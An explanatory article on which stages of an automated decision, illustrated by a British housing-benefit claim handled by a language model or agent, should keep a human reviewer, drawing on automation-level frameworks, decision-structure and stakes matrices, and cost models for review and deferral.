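# Which stages of an automated decision should keep a human reviewer

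## What are the stages of an automated decision, and what can a reviewer do at each?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case in which software does some or all of the work that an official or clerk would otherwise do. Banks use such software for loan applications, employers for job applications, and governments for benefit claims. The software need not use artificial intelligence (AI). *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines the term broadly enough to include a program that applies fixed rules to a form. Wigan Council, a local authority in north-west England, told an enquirer that it had no AI in its benefits system, yet that system receives data from central government largely without human involvement. Staff step in before the automation starts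 or after it finishes, particularly when a change to someone's award must be checked manually.

Most automated decisions consist of several steps, each of which uses the output of the one before. A person could check any of these steps, but checking all of them would use up most of the time that automation saved. The choice of which steps to check depends on what a reviewer can see and still change at each one.

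The example throughout is a claim for housing benefit, a British payment towards rent that local councils administer. Suppose a council hands the work to a language model, a system that is trained on text and can read documents and write assessments of them. The claim goes through five steps. The software collects the documents (claim form, payslips, bank statements, tenancy agreement). It extracts facts from them, such as the rent and each week's wages. It assesses those facts, especially whether the claimant's income is stable. It recommends an award or a refusal. Finally, it issues the decision, and payments start if the claim is approved. A claimant who disagrees can appeal.

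Whether a claimant's income is stable can affect the award. British rules normally estimate average earnings from the five weeks before the claim if the employer pays weekly, or from the two months before if the employer pays monthly. If earnings fluctuate, the rules call for whatever other period gives a more accurate estimate. A warehouse worker who claims in early January might have averaged £260 a week over five weeks of Christmas overtime, but £205 over thirteen weeks. If the model classes this income as stable, it will calculate from £260, and the award will be too low or the claim will be refused. The figures in the file are all correct, but the model has made a wrong intermediate judgement, which is an assessment it makes on the way to the outcome and then relies on.

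### Five steps and four functions

The standard way to describe such a process comes from research on aircraft, control rooms and other machinery with human operators. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The five steps of the housing-benefit claim fit these functions as follows.

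| Step | Function | What a reviewer at this point can check and change |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Acquiring information | Whether a payslip is missing or belongs to someone else; can ask the claimant for more |
| Extract facts | Acquiring information, with some analysis | Each figure against the document it came from; can correct the figure |
| Assess the facts | Analysing information | Whether "income is stable" follows from the wages; can replace the judgement |
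| Recommend award or refusal | Selecting an action | Whether the outcome follows from the assessment; can reverse it or send the claim back |
| Issue the decision | Carrying out the action | Whether letter and payment match the decision; can hold them until they go out |

Extraction is hard to classify because it may involve both acquisition and analysis. Copying a closing balance from a bank statement is acquisition, but deciding whether a £200 transfer from the claimant's sister is a gift or income is analysis, even if the designer has filed it under "extract facts". A council that believes it has automated only the reading may therefore have automated some of the judging too. Norfolk County Council, in the east of England, limited its AI to acquisition when it automated an emergency fund for food and fuel in 2025. Dale reports in *Using AI automation to deliver rapid crisis support at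 scale* that the AI extracted only the name, address and closing balance, and did not interpret anyone's spending or look for fraud.

Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help. Further up, it offers a set of options, then a single suggestion. In the middle, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the next level it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at the one after that it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. A single scale like this makes it easy to rate a whole system with one number, as though more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Rating the four functions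 separately avoids part of the problem, because a council can then automate the reading completely and leave the choosing to an officer.

Norfolk's scheme went further and split a single function, selecting an action, between the system and staff. Fixed rules compared the extracted facts with the eligibility criteria. If a claim passed every check, the system made the award automatically. If it failed any, a member of staff took over, and only staff could refuse a claim. Dale reports that four members of staff handled 1,664 applications in one peak week, which would have required up to 32 full-time staff at past rates of manual processing. These figures measure speed and give no evidence of how many automatic awards were wrong.

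Parasuraman and colleagues thought the choice of a level of automation should depend first on how the automation affects the performance of the people who remain in the process, rather than on speed. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors came second. This order makes sense given what those people have to work with.

### Forms of human review

Sign-off means that the process cannot continue without a person's approval. It happens while the decision is still being made, which the EDPS considers the most consequential time for oversight because the reviewer can intervene before the output takes effect. At that point, the claimant has suffered at most a delay.

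What the officer sees depends on when the process stops for review. After extraction, the screen can show the payslip beside the model's figures, and any correction carries through to all the later steps. After the recommendation, the officer sees something like "refuse, income above the limit", probably with a summary that the same model wrote. The officer can reverse the recommendation, but will notice the warehouse worker's overtime only by opening the payslips and asking why the wages jumped in December. As the EDPS points out, recommendations often rest on a series of analytical steps and decisions that the system has already taken, and an officer who accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it makes the process automated again. Other research examines how often reviewers do this. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that UK data-protection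 law attaches specific safeguards to significant decisions that software takes alone, but not to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Some steps also take more work to sign off than others. The EDPS compares confirming that a picture shows a person driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offence, which needs more time. An officer can match a wage to a payslip in seconds, but to decide whether thirteen weeks of wages amount to a stable income, the officer has to read all thirteen and perhaps telephone the employer. A council that allows two minutes for each task has in practice allowed enough time only for the payslip check.

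A sign-off can also cover a batch of cases. Staff checked Norfolk's award data for anything odd, such as an unusually high total, before it went to the partner organisations. This kind of check catches a fault that inflates hundreds of awards at once, but not a wrong closing balance for one household.

In escalation, a rule or the model flags a single case and passes it to a person. The reviewer gets the file, ideally with the reason for the flag, and usually has more discretion than in a sign-off because there may be no recommendation yet. No decision has been sent at this point, and the reviewer can ask the claimant for papers or finish the claim manually. Norfolk escalated claims with non-standard documents and claims the software had read with low confidence. In a similar welfare example from the EDPS, a system that checks eligibility should alert an official when income records conflict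 with the income the claimant declared, or when someone describes hardship but has no documents to prove it.

Escalation is weak because the reviewer never sees cases that aren't flagged. The EDPS warns that a system may even register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers built no explicit mechanism for handing the case over. The warehouse worker's claim would probably go unflagged under either kind of rule, because the payslips are legible and the wages match what the claimant declared.

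In later review, a person checks every case or a sample after the action. The reviewer has the complete file, including the outcome, and can compare many files, which an officer who signs off one claim at a time cannot easily do. If overtime was treated as regular pay in forty January claims in a row, the pattern will stand out. The reviewer can correct the awards and have the fault in the system repaired. By then, though, the letters have been sent, and either the money has been paid out or the rent has gone unpaid. The council can pay arrears of benefit, but that won't reverse an eviction.

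Reviewing every case after the decision takes as many hours of reading as approving every case beforehand, and its only advantage is that claimants don't have to wait. Reviewing a sample takes less time but leaves most errors outside the sample uncorrected. A random sample can be used to estimate how common errors are, but many samples aren't random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department has said that staff will make all the decisions, but the model determines which claims they review under the scheme. If it selects well, staff will find more errors per hour than they would in a random sample. The error rate among the selected claims will then be a poor guide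 to the rest, and a type of error that the model does not associate with risk could continue for years.

Unlike the other forms of review, an appeal starts with the claimant. Ipswich Borough Council's *If you disagree with our Housing Benefit decision* sets out the usual route. The claimant can ask for a written statement of reasons, and has one month from the date of the decision letter to ask the council to look again. An officer who did not make the original decision then reviews it. The claimant can also appeal to an independent tribunal, usually a single barrister or solicitor, and bring evidence to the hearing.

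Claimants who appeal can use knowledge that no official has. Thurrock Council's *Challenging a benefit decision* tells claimants that their letter will contain the income and household circumstances behind the assessment, and that they should check these carefully. The warehouse worker can check the extracted facts from memory, and will know at once that the £260 was Christmas money. The intermediate judgement is harder to check, because a letter can give the income figure without the reason for choosing five weeks over thirteen, and the claimant may have to request a fuller explanation to learn why.

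Appeals are also slow. Shelter, a British housing charity, says in its guidance *housing benefit revisions and appeals* that a first-tier tribunal can take three to eight months to decide a case, and the claimant may be short of rent throughout. Appeals also correct only the errors that leave claimants with too little, because a claimant who receives too much has little reason to complain and may not know. A council that judged its software by the number of successful appeals would miss overpayments, as well as refusals that claimants were too tired or confused to contest.

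### Fixed pipelines and agents

All of this assumes that every claim goes through the same five steps in the same order. That is true in a fixed pipeline, where a designer lists the steps in advance. It may not be true when the council uses an agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the sequence of steps. Predefined code controls it in a workflow, while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both can use the same language model, so the presence of AI doesn't distinguish them.

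Every claim passes from extraction to assessment, so a designer can make the pipeline pause naturally between those stages. Anthropic describes automatic checks on intermediate steps that confirm the process is still on track, and a human reviewer can sign off at the same point.

An agent might be told only to decide the claim and given tools for opening documents, searching payroll records, writing to the claimant, calculating an award and sending a letter. On one claim, it opens the bank statements first, finds a gap in the wages, searches the payroll records and goes back to the payslips. On the next, it calculates the award almost immediately. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* describes agents as adapting their course to feedback and intermediate results. The agent may therefore judge whether income is stable in the middle of a search, judge it twice with different answers,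 or never put the judgement in writing. An officer can't be assigned to review the claim "after the assessment", because the assessment no longer happens at a fixed point.

The designer still knows which tools the agent has, and can therefore require human approval for a specific action. For example, an officer might have to approve every letter before it goes out, regardless of how the agent produced it. This protects the last of the five steps about as well as it would in a pipeline. It protects the assessment much less, because the assessment is already part of the result by the time the officer sees it. Anthropic also mentions pausing agents at checkpoints for human feedback and capping the number of rounds they may run, and warns that agents' errors can compound.

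How far an agent works without people is its autonomy, and researchers measure it in several ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes measures that look at the agent's performance, at the agent's role and at the user's role. The measure by the user's role is the most useful for placing reviews. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the person to do. Applied to the council, they look like this:

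- As an operator, the officer works the claim and calls on the agent for help.
- As a collaborator, the officer shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a consultant, the officer gives feedback and preferences when the agent asks, but no longer edits the work directly.
- As an approver, the officer hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed, or when an action needs consent.
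- As an observer, the officer can read the activity log and switch the whole thing off, and has no other control.

Approving is the same as sign-off or escalation, and observing is close to later review, with the added ability to stop the agent in an emergency. Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework written for a large company, includes the same separation in its procedure. An assessment of what an agent can do informs the level of autonomy the company allows but does not determine it.

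However, these levels describe the agent as a whole, so they share some of the old ten-level scale's problems. An officer in the approver's role may control the sending of letters but not the reading of payslips. Two councils could both report "approver" with reviewers at quite different points in the claim. Much also depends on which actions count as needing approval, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent told to ask before anything consequential may not reliably recognise what is consequential. For example, closing a claim because a document hasn't arrived can look like routine administration, even though it is a refusal for the claimant.

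## How do decision structure and stakes help choose which steps to review?

Most published advice on dividing work between people and software uses two criteria, decision structure and stakes. Decision structure is how far stated rules and available data determine the right output of a step. Stakes are the harm done if an error in the step goes uncorrected, including how hard that harm is to undo. The usual advice is to automate a step if its rules are clear and its stakes are low, and to keep a person in charge if the rules don't determine the right output and a mistake would be serious. Several steps of a benefit claim fit neither description, and the advice for those steps conflicts.

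### Structure within a decision

The idea of structure goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he placed decisions on a continuum from "programmed" to "nonprogrammed". Programmed decisions are repetitive and routine, and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for them. Simon described nonprogrammed decisions as novel, unstructured and consequential.

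That description combines several properties. One of Simon's reasons for handling a decision individually was its importance, so a decision with a clear rule could still count as nonprogrammed. A council placing reviews needs to distinguish importance from the lack of a clear rule, because they give the officer different work. The officer has to make a judgement when the rule doesn't settle the case, but only has to check that the software followed the rule when it is clear and a mistake would be serious.

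*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) replaced Simon's terms with "structured" and "unstructured", which sounded less tied to computers. Some of its examples show that a decision's importance doesn't determine how structured it is. An oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is strategic, but it can largely be settled with economic models. Assigning jobs to machines on a factory floor is everyday work, but there was no good automatic method for it in 1971.

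Gorry and Morton also judged structure phase by phase, using Simon's three phases of finding a problem that calls for a decision, designing possible solutions, and choosing one. Reordering stock can have structure in all three. The software detects that stock has fallen below a set level, calculates the quantity with a formula, and sends the order. If one or two phases lack structure, the decision is semi-structured, and Gorry and Morton proposed dividing it between a person and the computer. For example, when a problem is hard to find but easy to solve, a person can search for it with the computer's help and leave the rest to the computer.

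The assessment of the warehouse worker's income divides in a similar way. Someone has to notice that the wages fluctuate, list the periods that might represent them better, and pick one. Software can easily list the periods. It can also detect many of the fluctuations if the council gives it a rule, such as passing a claim to an officer whenever the five-week and thirteen-week averages differ by more than 10%. The worker's £260 is 27% above £205, so this rule would flag the claim. Picking the period has the least structure, because the regulations require only that it give a more accurate estimate. One reasonable officer might use thirteen weeks and another a full year. The software could therefore assess most claims by itself and leave officers the ones with irregular wages.

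This works only if the council collects thirteen weeks of payslips. The standard calculation needs just five, but if the council asks for only five, the software has five weeks of overtime and nothing to compare them with. How structured the assessment is therefore depends partly on what the council collected two steps earlier.

Gorry and Morton expected the boundary between structured and unstructured work to move. Well-paid middle managers once handled stock reordering, until a formula did better than most of them, on average, for standard items. Gorry and Morton thought a task's structure depended on how well people currently understood it, and they insisted that designers model the decision process before building a system for it. By that test, a step is structured only if someone can state how to reach the right answer, even if a language model can already produce a fluent one.

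*An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, found firm support for the claim that different types of system need different kinds of information. This is some evidence that the framework's categories describe real differences, but not that companies make fewer mistakes when they use those categories to decide what to automate.

### The MIT CISR matrix

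Gorry and Morton classified decisions by structure and level of management, from daily operations up to strategy. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 executive briefing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), replaces level of management with stakes. Its "AI Decision Matrix" sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is more ambiguous, and so less structured, when the data determine the answer less clearly. Risk covers the consequences of a wrong decision and whether the company can reverse it. The matrix has four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

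| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | MIT CISR's advice | Example from One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a process owner watching for patterns | Selecting groups of customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Set guardrails; people monitor and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let people experiment with AI and judge the results | Producing ideas and content for campaigns |
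| Strategic | High | High | People lead, while AI gathers data and offers options | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's practice only partly matches the table. Selecting customers is a routine decision, and an agent that turns marketers' requests into database queries has cut the time it takes by 60%. Marketing staff still review the selections before a campaign starts, but may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it. In the network, where the matrix calls for human leadership, an agent recommends how to manage power use and people decide, because the decision involves trade-offs between cost, reliability and customers' experience. But the company has also gradually added more "closed-loop" automation there, in which software acts on its own analysis.

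MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, generating and evaluating options, recommending or authorising one, and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, holding someone accountable for them and updating the system. For routine decisions, people frame the problem in advance, and software handles acting and learning under a process owner. For strategic decisions, senior people handle framing and learning, and AI supports the acting.

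All five steps of the benefit claim, from collecting the documents to sending the letter, fall under acting, so the division doesn't help a council choose between a check after extraction and a check after the recommendation. It is more useful for work outside the individual claim. Someone has to decide in advance how much wages may fluctuate before an officer looks at them, and someone has to notice afterwards that refusals were unusually high in January. MIT CISR wants a named person with authority to change the system when that happens. One NZ deploys no agent without a business owner who answers for its results, and the chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciled accounts.

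A council needs to adapt MIT CISR's definition of risk before using it, because the financial, operational and reputational impacts it lists mostly describe harm to the company. By those measures, a wrongful refusal might look minor, since it saves the council money and the claimant may never appeal. MIT CISR also says companies should make explicit who bears the consequences. In a benefit claim, that is mainly the claimant, so the council should rate the stakes by how the decision affects the claimant's ability to pay rent.

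A step's stakes also depend on who already checks it. MIT CISR classes campaign content as low-risk partly because people can revise mistakes before they matter. One NZ's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, and the briefing says this moves the work from exploratory to strategic. The work is as ambiguous as before, but fewer people can catch a bad idea before it reaches customers. A council could rate extraction as low-stakes because officers correct misread figures, then wrongly use that rating to justify removing the officers. To avoid this, it should rate each step as though nobody would check it.

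MIT CISR based the matrix on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews are a reasonable source on how large companies think about the problem, but the briefing doesn't compare companies that used the matrix with companies that didn't. Its figures for One NZ measure speed and volume. For instance, agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, but that figure doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong.

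### A longer list of criteria

Decision structure and stakes leave out many relevant factors. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), by Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists eighteen criteria compiled from earlier research. Some break structure into parts, such as the number of steps, how much cases vary, and whether the work needs knowledge that experts can't easily write down. Others concern whether workers need to know what happened in one task to do the next, would lose a skill they still need, or find the work meaningful. A last group covers the reasons for using AI, such as a need for speed or scale.

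Each answer earns more points the stronger the case for human involvement, and the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be. A low total suggests automation, a middling one suggests augmentation, in which AI informs a person who decides, and a high one suggests collaboration, in which the person and the AI work back and forth. The researchers tried this on nine scientific tasks, using interviews with 24 specialists. Photographing biological specimens scored 16, the lowest total and the only one that suggested automation. Copying the details on a specimen's label into a database, which closely resembles extracting figures from a payslip, scored 25, which suggested keeping a person involved.

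Irons and colleagues rated the photography task as high-stakes, and they gave stakes and unmanageable workload the most weight of all their criteria. The task still ranked as the best candidate for automation because it was so routine. Adding up points allows many small advantages to offset one serious danger. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that some criteria, such as an ethical reason for a person to decide, may have to override the total.

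Their ratings are also uncertain. Two researchers, both specialists who had helped write the questions, rated each task from the same interview material. On roughly 20% of the scores they gave opposite answers, such as yes and no, which they resolved by discussion. On another 15% one chose "medium" and the other "low" or "high". Two managers who place a step on MIT CISR's grid after a short meeting would probably disagree at least as often. A council could have two people rate each step separately and look more closely at any step where they disagree. Irons and colleagues see the list mainly as a guide to what developers should find out, and say that following it as a prescription may be too simplistic.

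The eighteen criteria describe the task as people do it now and mostly leave out how accurately software would do it. A council has to find that out separately, because software can misread even a regular payslip.

Novelty is usually a property of individual cases rather than steps. Extracting data from a thousand supermarket and warehouse payslips may be routine, but then a courier sends delivery app screenshots showing pay per drop, tips and fuel deductions. Irons and colleagues recommend automation for routine work and close collaboration between the person and the AI for novel instances, where neither has a ready solution. This supports escalating the courier's claim to council staff while the software continues to read the other payslips.

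A council should also consider observability, meaning whether anyone can tell that a step has gone wrong. An officer who doubts the rent figure can open the tenancy agreement to find the correct one. But no document in the file shows whether the warehouse worker's income is stable, so asking an officer to review the finding "income is stable" would achieve little. The council could first make the software record which weeks it used and what the average would have been over a longer period, so that the officer has something to check.

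Reversibility, which MIT CISR treats as part of risk, is worth rating separately from the size of an error. The council can pay back £390 to a claimant who lost £15 a week for six months, but it can't undo an eviction, even if the unpaid rent came to less. Errors can also become harder to reverse over time. A wrong refusal is easy to undo before the letter goes out, fairly easy a week later, and much harder once the landlord has gone to court. A check just before the letter goes out is therefore more useful for catching wrong refusals than small errors in the amount.

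### Clear rules and high stakes

Once the council has established a claimant's income and savings, deciding whether to refuse the claim mostly means applying rules, but someone could still lose their home if the refusal is wrong. MIT CISR would class this as a consequential decision and advise guardrails, with people monitoring the process and handling exceptions. Parasuraman and colleagues describe four functions that correspond roughly to the five steps of the claim. They advised only low to moderate automation of choosing and acting when the stakes are high.

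MIT CISR judges human review by what a person would add. At One NZ, having someone respond to every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome. When the right answer is well defined, the company can state in advance what must never happen and build the system around that. One NZ's leaders decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use that constraint to decide which interactions to automate and which need a person. They also introduce new agents to small groups of customers first. MIT CISR still reserves people for cases where the guardrails aren't enough.

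Parasuraman and colleagues worried that someone the system has excluded until it fails may not understand the situation well enough to take over. Irons and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found support for this concern. Automating the collection of information can improve people's awareness of the situation, while automating the decision tends to reduce it, and people who stay active in the decision recover better from failures. Another argument for human involvement is that people should have control over the decisions they have to answer for, especially when a lot is at stake.

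Researchers dispute how well such findings predict results in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning write that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which people worked with automation to control complex industrial processes. This weakens any general rule that automating the choice less leads to better outcomes. It doesn't show that guardrails work, and MIT CISR has no comparable tests.

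The two positions also come from different kinds of work. An operator who takes over a failing industrial process may have only minutes to understand it. A benefits officer can usually take until the next morning to read the payslips and phone the claimant, so being out of touch with the case does less damage. Loss of skill is a problem in both settings, though. If officers see only the exceptions, after a few years they may have little sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which makes an odd one harder to recognise.

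For the benefit claim, the choice between these positions depends mostly on whether a rule can detect the error. A telecoms company can check the price its agent quotes against the price list before the customer sees it, and a council can recalculate an award to catch arithmetic mistakes. But the warehouse worker's refusal would pass that check, because the calculation is correct for an income of £260. Guardrails work well for errors that break a stated rule. The case for having a person decide is stronger when the likely error is a wrong input that satisfies every rule, provided that person also looks at the inputs.

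A council can also treat the two possible outcomes differently, as Norfolk did when it let software make awards but left every refusal to staff. The rules were equally clear for both, but a wrong refusal was likely to do more harm. It can leave a household without food, whereas a wrong award from a crisis fund costs the council some money. For some decisions, the law requires a person whatever the grid suggests.

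### The five steps on the grid

The table below rates each step of the housing-benefit claim by structure and harm to the claimant, and gives the nearest type in MIT CISR's matrix.

| Step | Structure | Stakes | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | High, with a checklist | Low if a reminder follows; high if a missing paper closes the claim | Routine or consequential |
| Extract facts | High for printed figures; lower for an unexplained transfer | Low for the figure alone; high if it decides the claim | Routine or consequential |
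| Assess the facts | High for steady wages; low for fluctuating ones | High | Consequential or strategic |
| Recommend award or refusal | High once the assessment is fixed | High, above all for a refusal | Consequential |
| Issue the decision | High | High once the letter goes out | Consequential |

The clearest result is that an officer should assess fluctuating wages. Although the dispute is over £55 a week, the decision counts as "strategic" because reasonable officers could differ and the answer may decide whether the claimant can pay the rent. The recommendation and the letter have clear rules and high stakes, so the earlier disagreement over guardrails applies to them.

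Extraction is harder to classify. Suppose the limit on savings is £16,000 and the software misreads a bank balance of £1,940 as £19,400. It then finds the claimant over the limit, recommends a refusal and issues a matching letter. Every step after extraction has followed its rule correctly, so a guardrail that compared the recommendation with the savings limit would confirm the refusal.

If the council rates extraction by its immediate effect, an error is one wrong figure in a file, which an officer could correct in seconds. The step then counts as routine, the software does it alone, and the refusal goes out. If the council instead rates extraction by what an error can lead to, the step has the same stakes as the refusal. But a mistake in collecting or assessing the documents can also lead to a wrongful refusal. All five steps then have high stakes, so rating the stakes no longer helps the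 council choose between them.

Rating the step by the eventual refusal is more accurate, because stakes mean the harm from an uncorrected error. The council also needs to know how often the software misreads a balance, how likely a later step or the claimant is to expose the mistake, and how long a check takes, none of which appears on either axis. If misread balances are common and nothing later catches them, a quick check on this "routine" step could prevent more wrongful refusals per officer hour than a careful reading of every recommendation.

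## When is one review worth its cost?

A council can work out whether to review a single step from a few numbers. It needs the step's error rate, p, the cost of one review, c, and the stakes, L, in pounds. Without a review, the expected loss per claim is p × L. A perfect officer, who finds every error and never changes a correct output, reduces that loss to the cost of the review. The review therefore pays when p × L is greater than c, which is the same as

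p > c/L

Suppose the software assesses income wrongly in 4% of claims, an uncorrected error does £200 of harm, and a check takes an officer fifteen minutes and costs £5. If the check corrects every error, it breaks even at an error rate of 5/200, or 2.5%. At 4%, each £5 check prevents an average of £8 of harm.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories the same rule for parts that arrive from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product with a bad part in it. If the share of bad parts is below that ratio, it is cheapest to inspect none. If the share is above it, it is cheapest to inspect them all. Inspecting half is never cheapest. Nothing distinguishes one part from the next, so if inspecting one saves money on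 average, inspecting any other does too.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual share was 0.015%, and with sixty circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. At a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would save money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained a mistake. The actual share was 0.1%, which justified checking them all.

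The rule assumes conditions that a television factory meets more easily than a council does. The factory tests every finished set, a bad circuit always makes the set fail, and good circuits are available as replacements. A bad circuit therefore leads to a repair bill of known size. A council has no final test that exposes a benefit award based on the wrong weeks of wages, so L has to include the harm to the claimant as well as the time an officer spends correcting the file.

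The factory must also have a stable process and know its error rate. Papadakis, a quality supervisor who compared the rule with cases from manufacturing, calls it a critical assumption that the inspector receives no batches from an unstable period. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, called stability an achievement rather than a natural state for a manufacturing process, and thought a manufacturer without it could make no rational prediction about products or costs. A council that measured a 4% error rate in June may have a different rate in January, when payslips include Christmas overtime, and a new version of the model could change the rate overnight.

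Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item. In several cases Papadakis describes, factories failed to reach that point over a long period and had to keep inspecting every item indefinitely.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every bad part. An officer who reads payslips will miss some errors and occasionally "correct" something that was right. Let s be the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that the officer finds and corrects. Let f be the false overturn rate, the share of the model's correct outputs that the officer changes into wrong ones. If a false overturn does as much harm as a missed error, the review pays when

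p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·L

Suppose, for illustration, that the officer catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs. With the other numbers unchanged, the review prevents £4.80 of harm per claim but costs £8.84, made up of £5 in time and £3.84 in new errors. The council therefore loses £4.04 per claim, compared with a gain of £3 if the officer were perfect.

Even a 2% false overturn rate matters because it applies to the claims the model got right, which are the large majority. The table shows the average result for 1,000 claims at three error rates.

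| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs made wrong | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 4% | 40 | 24 | 19.2 | 35.2 |
| 3% | 30 | 18 | 19.4 | 31.4 |

When the model's error rate is 4%, the council spends £5,000 on officer time to remove about five errors, so the review breaks even only if each error does about £1,042 of harm. At 3%, the officer introduces more errors than they correct, so the review would do harm even if the officer worked for free. High stakes alone can't justify a review, because L multiplies the harm from false overturns as well as the harm the officer prevents. With these rates, an officer reduces the number of errors only when the model's error rate is above f/(s + f), or about 3.2%.

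The council can also try to improve the review. Halving the false overturn rate to 1%, perhaps by requiring officers to cite a document for every change, would lower the break-even stakes at a 4% error rate from £1,042 to £347.

Giving officers more time raises both the catch rate and the cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten minutes catches 86%, and fifteen catches 95%. The best length for a check depends on how often the software is wrong.

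As the software improves, a worker who always checks for the best length of time will spend less time on each case, but the same share of cases will still go out with an error. The software makes fewer errors, but the shorter check catches a smaller proportion of them. The share of cases with an error starts to fall only once the software is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. Until then, better software mainly saves time, and the council has to make errors easier to find if it wants fewer to get through. Lijo assumes that every correction is right, so the model has no false overturns.

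### Reviewing only doubtful cases

An average error rate can hide large differences between claims. Suppose the software is 99% likely to be right on each of 900 claims with steady wages, and 69% likely to be right on each of 100 claims with irregular wages. It still makes 40 errors in 1,000 claims, but 31 of them are in the smaller group. If the officer reviews only that group, each review prevents £37.20 of harm and costs £7.76, counting new errors. Each review then gains the council £29.44, compared with a loss of £4.04 per claim when the officer reviews the whole caseload. This assumes the officer does as well on irregular wages as on steady ones, which may be optimistic.

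The general rule for picking such cases comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow worked on pattern recognition, and allowed a system to decline to classify an item, at a fixed cost. This is called the reject option. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule, the system should abstain when the expected loss from classifying the item is greater than the cost of rejecting it. In the council's case, let q be the model's probability of being right on a particular claim. The expected loss from accepting its output is (1 − q)·L, and a perfect review costs c. The claim should go to an officer when

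q < 1 − c/L

This rule is the same as the earlier one, except that it uses the claim's own chance of error instead of the average. If a review costs £5 and £200 is at stake, the model's confidence should be at least 97.5% before the council accepts its output without review.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that must either act or call a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as calling a person, the model should act only when it is at least 75% sure. The paper also proves that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost, so how well the threshold works depends on the model's calibration.

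An imperfect reviewer lowers the threshold. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) subtracts r, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review, which gives 1 − r − c/L. For the officer in the example, the threshold drops from 97.5% to about 92.7%. A claim on which the model is 95% sure should then go through without review, because the officer's time and mistakes would cost more than the errors caught. If reviewers are expensive or inaccurate enough, the threshold falls to zero and they should review nothing.

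The time a review takes and its chance of correcting an error depend on what the reviewer has to look for. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits before payment. In the simulation, a reviewer who searches one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. A reviewer who checks a specific discrepancy flagged by an AI system takes five minutes and, if the error is real, has an 80% chance of correcting it.

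The simulation aimed to bring payment errors below 6% of benefits, the level at which states will have to start paying part of the benefit bill. Selecting cases by statistical risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. These results depend on assumed review times and correction rates, and the simulated reviewers never introduce errors into correct cases.

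### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends a claim to a person when the model's prediction is uncertain, but the person's judgment may be even less certain. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The model should hand the case over more readily when the doctor knows the illness well.

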